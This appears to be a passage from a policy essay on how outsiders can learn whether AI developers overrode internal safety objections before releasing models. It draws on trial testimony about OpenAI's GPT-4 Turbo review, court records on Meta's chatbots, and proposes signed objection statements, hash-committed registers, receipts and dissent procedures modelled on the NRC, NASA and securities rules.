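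Murati risked prosecution for perjury if she lied, which makes her statement better evidence than an anonymous quotation. She now runs a competing AI company, so she may have an interest in damaging OpenAI. But she also gave evidence that helped Altman, saying that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify firing him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

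The jury heard two more witnesses on safety and oversight the next day, according to a Local News Matters report that Piedmont Exedra republished. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, said in a recorded deposition that the company's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The board can make little use of its power to reverse a release decision if its members can't rely on what they're told.

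Rosie Campbell worked on a team at OpenAI that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at almost any mental task. She said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products, and that she left after learning in late 2024 that it would dissolve her team. In the Local News Matters report, neither she nor McCauley described a specific safety objection that an executive rejected.

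Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her evidence needs more support than Murati's. Her testimony also concerns what the directors knew, and the safety staff may not have objected to the launch.

OpenAI denied Musk's claims. It said that he had wanted a for-profit structure himself, sued only after failing to get control, and was trying to harm a competitor. On 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman about the accusations of dishonesty. According to Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. It mentions no specific answer to Murati's claim about the lawyers.

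### Three incidents that people confuse

Murati's story and a test that Microsoft carried out in India are separate events, though press accounts often conflate them. Both events, and a third, involve a joint safety board on which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed models. This board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The details come from the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, whose account *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and thezvi's *OpenAI #12* both summarise.

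| Incident | What Hagey's sources say happened | Who they say received false or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 enhancements | Altman said the joint safety board had approved three. It had approved one | The directors, until one of them, Helen Toner, found out |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft tested the model without the joint board's approval | The directors, whom Altman didn't tell |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman said the legal department had decided the model didn't need the joint board's review. The head lawyer denied saying so | Murati |

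The summaries differ on Altman's role in Microsoft's test in India. According to thezvi, Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* blames him only for not reporting it. If Microsoft acted alone, outsiders can learn little from its test about how OpenAI decides on releases.

Murati's testimony fits the GPT-4 Turbo incident. Molo evidently had the same model in mind on 7 May when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert on non-profits. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer doesn't help establish that Altman did this, because an expert witness in his position takes the lawyer's facts as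 given.

If Molo's assumption is correct, this was a bypass and not an override, because nobody gave the joint board the model to review. Murati's reported testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman gave her what she believes was a false reason for skipping the review. It doesn't establish whether the review then took place, and it doesn't mention a safety employee asking to hold the model back. Thezvi makes what seems a sensible distinction, considering the decision to skip this review "not crazy" but lying about the lawyers' opinion unacceptable.

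The story has less independent support than it appears to have. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on the board, wrote a memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. In the *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*, he says most or all of the screenshots he used came from Murati. Thezvi infers that she was also a source for Hagey. The memo, the article and the testimony may therefore all rest largely on one person. The screenshots are still useful because OpenAI could check them against its own Slack records and expose any fakes.

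### A verdict on the filing date

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept arguments about the dangers of AI away from the jury. Before the jurors came in on 30 April, Molo told her that "we could all die" because of AI. She answered that she wouldn't permit such statements in front of them, Delouya, Gold and Maruf reported in *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

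The limit was reasonable, since the jury had to decide whether the defendants had betrayed a charity. But it meant that evidence about safety reviews was admitted only where it helped show that OpenAI had left its mission or that Altman was dishonest. Musk's lawyers needed a few striking examples, so they had no reason to go through every release and ask who had objected, as an auditor would.

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Altman had misled Murati or whether a model had skipped its review, so the outcome doesn't support OpenAI or its critics on those points.

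The evidence remains available even though Musk lost. An archive on Hugging Face describes and links to trial exhibits, including Slack posts and text messages from the days after the board fired Altman. On 21 May, a judge in New York also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a group of copyright suits depositions from the Musk case by Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI's corporate representative, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). She thought they might be relevant to whether OpenAI's use of copyrighted works was commercial. Lawyers in those suits have little reason to search the depositions for safety objections.

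### Thirty months from launch to testimony

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. The jury watched Murati's deposition 30 months later, on 6 May 2026, when the model was several generations out of date. Musk had filed his suit nine months after the announcement, and the litigation took the other 21 months.

Hagey had already published the story in March 2025, less than 17 months after the launch and more than a year before the trial. The trial added a named witness under oath, which was an improvement because readers of Hagey's article had to trust her judgment of people she couldn't name.

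The improvement was also expensive. Schizer estimated that he alone had earned between $300,000 and $375,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Few people who want to know about a safety review could afford a lawsuit like this, and Musk himself was suing over something else.

The testimony might easily never have become public. Khaleej Times reports that Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial. If he had settled with all the defendants, no jury would have heard Murati's deposition.

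### What the Raines and Florida allege

Plaintiffs' claims in a complaint can go well beyond what anyone has proved. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and squeezed its safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who had asked for more time to look for dangerous flaws.

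If the last allegation is true, it describes an override. It goes beyond the 2024 reporting on GPT-4o, in which employees complained about the rushed tests but nobody was known to have asked for a delay. The Raines' lawyers might have another source, or they might have drawn a strong conclusion from the same reports. Outsiders can't tell which from the complaint, because lawyers can make allegations that they expect discovery to support.

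Even a ruling in the Raines' favour might not show whether Altman overruled anyone. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. A decision to let the case go ahead would therefore be no evidence that he did. The Raines could also win at trial by proving that ChatGPT was badly designed, without proving how OpenAI decided to launch it.

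Plaintiffs have a strong reason to look for evidence that a company rejected a safety warning, because California allows punitive damages when a company consciously disregards people's safety. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in November 2025 and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. No court appears to have ruled on whether Sam Altman overruled his safety staff.

Florida's suit against OpenAI also appears to be unresolved. The state wants an injunction, so it would have to focus on what OpenAI's models may do next. Past arguments over launches might matter only as evidence that the company ignores warnings.

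A lawsuit brought by a state is still a promising source of information for outsiders. The arbitration clauses that users accept generally don't bind a state, and it has less reason than a grieving family to accept money in return for silence. But it faces the same protective orders and privilege claims, and its lawyers may settle for a promise of better safeguards before any documents become public.

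### Meta's chatbots and minors

Records from a case against Meta come much closer to showing both what safety staff advised and what was then decided. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company over child safety on its platforms and obtained internal emails and messages through discovery. Reuters reported on them in January 2026, when they had just become public. They concerned AI companions, chatbots that users could talk to as characters, including romantically.

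In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the rules for companions to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. In March, an employee wrote that the team had pushed hard for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of AI had refused and called it Zuckerberg's decision.

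New Mexico presented this as a chief executive rejecting his safety staff's advice. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead. It pointed out that, according to the same records, Zuckerberg said explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and adults shouldn't be able to create romantic chatbots that portray minors.

Both sides have a point, because the records contain two separate pieces of advice. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted Sinha's, at least according to another employee's account of his views. The request for parental controls looks more like an overridden objection, because staff who worked on safety asked for them as a change to the terms of the release, and Meta made its companions available to teenagers without them.

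The records that Reuters described don't establish what Zuckerberg knew, because they contain only other people's accounts of what he thought. The employee was repeating what other managers had said about his decision, and those managers may have used his name to end an argument. He might have rejected parental controls after hearing the safety team's reasons, or he might never have heard them. His own reply to the request would settle this.

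Even so, an outsider can learn far more from these records than from Murati's testimony, because they include the names of safety officials, what those officials advised, and dates. The records took about two years to come out, and parents learned about the dispute in the same month that Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

### Do lawsuits make companies write less down?

A company that reads about Meta's emails may conclude that its staff should stop writing such things. If safety researchers then raise objections only by phone or in messages to lawyers, the lawsuits that exposed a few old overrides will have made future ones harder to find.

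The best evidence that this happens comes from the US Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's search engine. The department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into ordinary business emails so that it could later claim privilege. Google also let many internal chats auto-delete after a day. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, though he didn't punish it for this.

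Lawyers may also influence what researchers write. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta couldn't use privilege to withhold certain documents about its research on teenagers. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings in order to reduce the company's legal liability. Meta disputed her reading. If she was right, this is worse than a shift from email to phone calls, because some evidence about the risk would never exist.

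But people keep writing things down even when they have good reason to expect a lawsuit. Meta's staff wrote their blunt messages about chatbots in 2024, less than three years after a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked thousands of internal documents and set off a wave of lawsuits. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about unmonitored tests in 2026, when the company was already fighting lawsuits from Musk and the Raines. An employee worried about a danger may want a written record because she expects somebody to ask later who knew.

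Hiding records also carries legal risks. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant documents. When the games company Epic sued Google, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume chats missing from Google's records would have hurt its case, and Google lost. A developer with a good reason for overruling an objection also benefits from recording that reason at the time, since a jury may not believe an explanation that first appears after a lawsuit begins.

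Fear of leaks can have the same effect as fear of lawsuits. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. The memo survived anyway and became an exhibit.

None of this shows how many objections go unwritten. The Google evidence makes it hard to believe that all of them are written down, while the Meta and OpenAI messages suggest that many still are. Senior executives, whose records outsiders most need, are probably the most likely to avoid putting things in writing, because they get the most legal training and have the most to lose. A tester's email asking for a delay may therefore survive more often than the reply explaining why the company launched anyway.

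## Ways to make a developer's own statement checkable

A developer could publish a signed *objection statement* with every release, disclosing whether it left any safety objection unresolved, so that outsiders wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to find out. None of the leading developers appears to publish such a statement. Outsiders would have little reason to believe one unless somebody could catch a false one, so the main task in designing it is to give other people the means to contradict it.

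### What the statement would contain

Take the invented biosecurity lead again, whose chief executive launched on 1 March although she had asked him to wait six weeks for better tests. An honest statement about that launch might read:

> We released this model on 1 March after completing the required safety review. Safety staff recorded three objections, and we met the conditions of two. The third was unresolved at release. A member of staff responsible for biological risk wanted further tests first. The chief executive knew this and approved the release because the previous model had passed a fuller set of tests.

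The statement has to mention the review because a company that had bypassed it could otherwise truthfully report no objections.

The person who approved the release should sign the statement. The head of the safety team should also sign, to confirm the number of objections, because an approver who signs alone can later claim that a memo never reached him. Each objector should see the sentence about her objection before publication and be free to attach a short reply.

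The company can say it thinks it has answered an objection, but it must count the objection as unresolved until the objector withdraws it or gets what she asked for. It may withhold names, test results and any description of a weakness in its safeguards, but it must disclose the number of objections, the broad type of risk, and whether the person who approved the release knew about the objections.

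The company has to publish a statement for every release, even when it has nothing to report. If publishing is optional, outsiders can't tell whether a missing statement means the company overrode its safety team or just didn't get around to publishing one.

### What a signature is worth

Suppose for simplicity that for each release a company either signs the sentence "we left no safety objection unresolved" or publishes nothing, and that, as before, 200 of 1,000 releases involve an override. Companies truthfully sign for 784 (98%) of the 800 releases without an override and publish nothing for the other 16, perhaps because legal review was slow. They falsely sign for 40 (20%) of the 200 releases with an override and publish nothing for the other 160.

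Of the 824 signed releases, 40 involved an override, so a signature lowers the probability of an override from 20% to about 5%. Of the 176 unsigned releases, 160 involved one, so a missing signature raises it to about 91%. (All these inputs are invented.)

| Overrides with a false signature | Other releases with a signature | Probability of an override after a signature | Probability after a missing signature |
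|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 5% | 91% |
| 80% | 98% | 17% | 71% |
| 20% | 80% | 6% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

If companies sign falsely after 80% of overrides, a signature still leaves about a 17% probability of an override, hardly better than the 18% left by a casual denial in the earlier example. If honest companies also forget to sign 20% of the time, a signature is equally likely with or without an override, so outsiders learn nothing from it.

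A signature therefore helps only if the penalty for signing falsely is large enough to deter lying. Suppose a false signature saves a company $10 million in lost sales and bad publicity. If the company has a 30% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed about $33 million. With a 90% chance, about $11 million is enough. SB 53's maximum penalty for a false statement is $1 million per violation, which is too little in either case.

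A penalty on the person who signs the developer's statement would probably work better than a fine that the company pays. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the US have had to certify financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. But even a severe penalty deters little if nobody can prove the lie, so the people who objected have to be able to dispute the statement, and the records of their objections have to be available as evidence.

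### A register the company can't rewrite

The company controls its own records, so after a scandal it could delete an objection or add a backdated note in which the objector withdraws it. A *cryptographic commitment* would expose either change while letting the company keep the records secret for now.

A developer can make its register of objections checkable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. On launch day, the developer combines the register with a long random value and publishes the hash of the result. Later it reveals the register and the random value, either publicly or only to an auditor. Anyone who receives them can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

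Readers can try a toy version with a pocket calculator. Suppose the register is a single digit, the number of unresolved objections, and the random value has four digits. The toy function puts the register digit in front of the random value, squares the resulting number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973. A company with two unresolved objections draws the random value 7319, so it squares 27,319 and publishes the remainder, 8,279. When it later reveals 2 and 7319, anyone can repeat the calculation and get 8,279. If it instead claimed to have had no objections, they would square 07319, get 2,778 and know that it had changed the record.

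This toy function is much too weak for real use, because a dishonest company could claim no objections and a random value of 7373, which also gives 8,279. With a standard function such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute. The random value is needed because, without it, an outsider could hash "no objections", "one objection" and so on until one matched.

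The company should publish exactly one hash per release, somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper. If it could publish several, it could prepare a different register for each and later reveal the most flattering one. If it says it has lost the random value, outsiders should hold that against it.

A matching hash proves that the register existed on launch day and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the register was complete. The hash will still match if the company never entered the biosecurity lead's objection.

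### Receipts for the people who object

Receipts can show that a developer's statement left out an objection. When a biosecurity lead files an objection, for example, the system that records it gives her a receipt with an entry number, the time, a hash of her text and the company's digital signature, which anyone can check but only the company can produce. She can show the receipt without revealing what she wrote.

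The company also has to let her check that her entry is in the register without showing her everyone else's. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which means hashing each entry separately, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash is left to publish. In a register of 1,000 entries, she needs only ten other hashes to confirm that hers is included. If it isn't, she has proof of the omission signed by the company.

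Web browsers already rely on a similar system. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack such promises.

A company that leaves objections out of its statement can't know which objectors will show their receipts to an auditor or the Attorney General. If it omits three objections, and each objector independently has a 30% chance of showing her receipt, the company has a 66% chance of getting caught. The company also shouldn't be able to mark an objection as resolved without the objector's signature. Otherwise, it could list every objection and still falsely report that all of them were resolved before launch.

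Receipts don't help when someone objects by phone. One remedy is to require everyone who reviewed the model to file an entry before every launch, even if it only reads "no objection". A missing entry would then stand out, and the company could no longer claim that it had never asked. Managers might press staff to write "no objection", but many people would find it harder to knowingly sign a false statement than to say nothing.

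### Holding a report until a second one arrives

An employee may want to report a false statement but not want to be the only one who does. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose reducing this disadvantage of going first by having people give sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions set in advance. For instance, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint to be sent to the authorities only if someone else accuses the same person. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that corporate whistleblowers could use the same arrangement. The non-profit Callisto has run a matching service of this kind for survivors of sexual assault at American universities.

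Suppose six employees know about an override. Each has a 5% chance of reporting it openly, but a 30% chance of depositing a report in an escrow that keeps it sealed until a second report matches it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports openly is 26%, while the chance that at least two deposit reports is 58%. If only two employees know, escrow does slightly worse than open reporting, at 9% against 10%. If only one knows, escrow can't work. Escrow therefore works best for objections that many staff shared, but those are also the most likely to leak without it.

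The intermediary would need a form with fixed fields for the model, the release date and who refused the delay, because two free-text complaints might describe different events. She would also have to confirm that depositors work where they claim to. Otherwise a company could deposit a fake report to find out whether a real one had already been deposited.

No service appears to offer matched escrow to AI staff. The closest may be Third Opinion, run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information, but it doesn't hold reports until they match. An escrow would also raise a legal problem, because SB 53 doesn't list a private intermediary among the people an employee may safely report to. A law could add approved intermediaries to the list, or the intermediary could forward matched reports only to the Attorney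 General, though depositing a report might still breach a confidentiality agreement.

### Forty pages of rules for disagreeing about reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has had formal channels for staff dissent for more than twenty years. An employee can file a non-concurrence to disagree with a draft document, or a differing professional opinion to disagree with a position the agency has already adopted. The biosecurity lead's memo resembles a non-concurrence because the decision was still open when she wrote it.

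NRC (2023) sets out the agency's procedure for differing opinions. The employee must explain in writing how her view differs from the agency's, how much it matters for safety, what could happen if the agency ignores it and what she would do instead. A panel of experts who took no part in the disputed decision then reviews it, and she may suggest members. A senior manager decides and must give reasons in enough detail for "an independent reader" to follow them. Employees can appeal to the top of the agency, but contractors can't. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years.

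The NRC also requires staff who make a recommendation to its commissioners to report any differing opinion on it and how the agency dealt with that opinion. If the opinion concerns a document they are sending to the commissioners, they must include the case file. In one paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, for example, staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence on part of the plan. A similar rule would be especially useful at an AI developer, because a chief executive who received every launch recommendation in this form could hardly claim not to have known about the objections.

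The public sees less, because managers decide what comes out even when the objector asks for her file's release, and the agency's weekly public bulletin omits the cases they keep private. Outsiders can still request files under freedom of information law, but that law doesn't apply to AI companies. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) lists a differing opinion from October 2008 that the agency released in April 2010 in answer to a request. That 18-month delay is long, but it is a year shorter than the delay before the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. The appeal papers followed in June, in NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010). The agency appears to number its cases by year, so an outsider who finds number 004 can tell that there are three others to ask for. An AI developer should number the cases in its register the same way.

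NRC staff use these channels about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The NRC used to aim to settle a differing opinion within 135 business days, a target it sometimes missed, while non-concurrences took 59. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–21 business days for differing opinions and 11–15 for non-concurrences. Two pilot cases averaged 7.5 business days, which would still have been too slow for the biosecurity lead, who filed nine calendar days before the launch. An AI developer that adopted such a process would have to hold the launch until the review was finished or publish the objection as unresolved.

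### When NASA's chief engineer voted no

NASA strengthened its process for dissent after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Managers had not acted on engineers' worries about damage to the shuttle's wing. Under the formal process, the two sides write down which facts they agree on and which they dispute, then take the disagreement to the next level of management and, if needed, as high as the agency's administrator. Someone who disagrees but is willing to support the decision can also have that recorded, which makes it easier to distinguish a doubt from an objection.

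The most useful comparison is NASA's decision in June 2006 to launch the shuttle Discovery. Foam from the fuel tank had caused the loss of Columbia, and NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that foam damage would mainly endanger the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor stood by their votes but didn't appeal, partly for the same reason.

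NASA told the press about the disagreement more than two weeks before the launch on 4 July. Outsiders knew all four facts while there was still time to argue about them: two senior officials had objected, they were competent and informed, the man who decided had heard them, and he was going ahead anyway. The case shows that an organisation can announce an override, defend it and carry on. Discovery came home safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, because even a launch with a 5% chance of disaster usually goes well.

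NASA is a public agency that had just lost seven astronauts, and journalists were waiting outside the meeting. An AI company has much less reason to volunteer that it overrode safety objections, so the rules for listed companies may be a closer model.

### Directors who resign and auditors who leave

US securities rules already require companies to disclose some internal disagreements. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows that was the reason, the company must publicly describe the disagreement within four business days. It must also file anything the director wrote about the circumstances of her resignation, and let her respond to the company's account in a letter, which it must publish too.

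A company that changes auditors has to report serious disagreements with the former auditor over roughly the previous two years, including ones they settled. It must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. The rule excludes early differences of opinion that disappeared once the auditor had more facts. A developer's statement about safety objections could use the same exception, so that a tester's question doesn't count as an objection if someone answers it to her satisfaction the next day.

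Hewlett-Packard showed in 2006 how a company might try to avoid the rule on directors. Tom Perkins resigned from its board over the way it had handled an investigation into boardroom leaks. The company reported his departure without giving a reason, arguing that he had quarrelled with the chairman, not the company. Perkins contested this, and Hewlett-Packard disclosed the dispute less than four months after he left. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2007 that the company had broken the rule, but imposed no fine. The rule worked because Perkins was free to contradict the company.

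These rules now bind most of the leading AI developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, the "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026) that owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (WBUR, *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq*, 2026). The exception is OpenAI, which has not yet listed. Sam Altman had already moved the likely date to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026), and EconoTimes now puts it in the first half of that year (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

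The rule on directors could matter most at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If one of them resigned because Anthropic had released a model over its safety staff's objections, the company would have to describe the disagreement within days. Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's board rules because its founders hold a majority of the votes, but this rule still applies.

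The rule would still miss most overrides. It doesn't apply to a director who disagrees but stays, or to one who says she is leaving for personal reasons. At OpenAI, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board in November 2023 as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Even if the company had been listed, its lawyers might have argued that neither had resigned over a disagreement. More importantly, the rule doesn't cover safety staff. A company can usually let its head of safety go without giving investors a reason, or even telling them. Regulators or legislators could extend the rule to that post, giving a head of safety who resigned over a release the same right of reply as a director.

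### Would publication silence the objectors?

Staff may not object if they know that the public will hear about their objections. Some evidence for this comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish word-for-word transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals after this decision.

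This is a good argument against publishing the memos. An objection statement reveals much less, because it names and quotes no one. If a company has only one biosecurity lead, outsiders might still guess that she objected, but the company that can fire her already knows, because she told it.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee candour either. The NRC keeps many of its dissent files private, yet in 2018 Renee Pedersen, who had managed its dissent programmes for years, wrote an internal study of reprisals and a "chilling effect" among its staff. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum 2018) is by a critic of the agency, but Utility Dive also describes a culture in which employees expected to suffer for raising concerns. The small number of cases the NRC handles each year may therefore reflect fear as well as agreement, even though its current rules forbid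 reprisals and ask managers to consider rewarding valuable dissent. Staff at an AI developer would probably worry more about their manager's reaction than about an anonymous line in a public statement.

An executive might become less candid if he has to publish that he overruled an objection. He may instead privately persuade the objector to withdraw it, which is fine unless he does so by hinting at her promotion prospects rather than by giving her good reasons. An auditor who later asks her why she withdrew the objection has some chance of finding out which he did.

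### Trivial objections and dangerous details

Staff could also flood the register with minor complaints, or object to everything so that nobody can blame them later. Flooding doesn't seem to be much of a problem at the NRC, where employees can file about almost anything related to its mission but file few cases. But Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues raised weren't very significant for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced nuclear energy, had also argued in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) that the agency shouldn't spend disproportionate effort on differing views. The NRC now ranks each case by its importance for safety and spends more on the serious ones.

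A developer could rank objections in the same way to decide how much time to spend on each. It shouldn't use the ranking to decide which ones to count, because a manager who wants to launch soon will judge many objections to be minor. Requiring objectors to say what would satisfy them, as the NRC's form does by asking for alternatives, would discourage most frivolous objections with little extra work.

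The worry about revealing dangerous details is easier to answer. The sentence "one objection concerning biological risk was unresolved" doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and a published hash reveals nothing about the register if the random value is long enough. The sentence might encourage malicious users to probe the model's biological safeguards, particularly in the first days after launch, so a company could reasonably publish the number of objections at once and the type of risk a few months later. If disclosing the type of risk even then seems too dangerous, the company should probably reconsider the launch.
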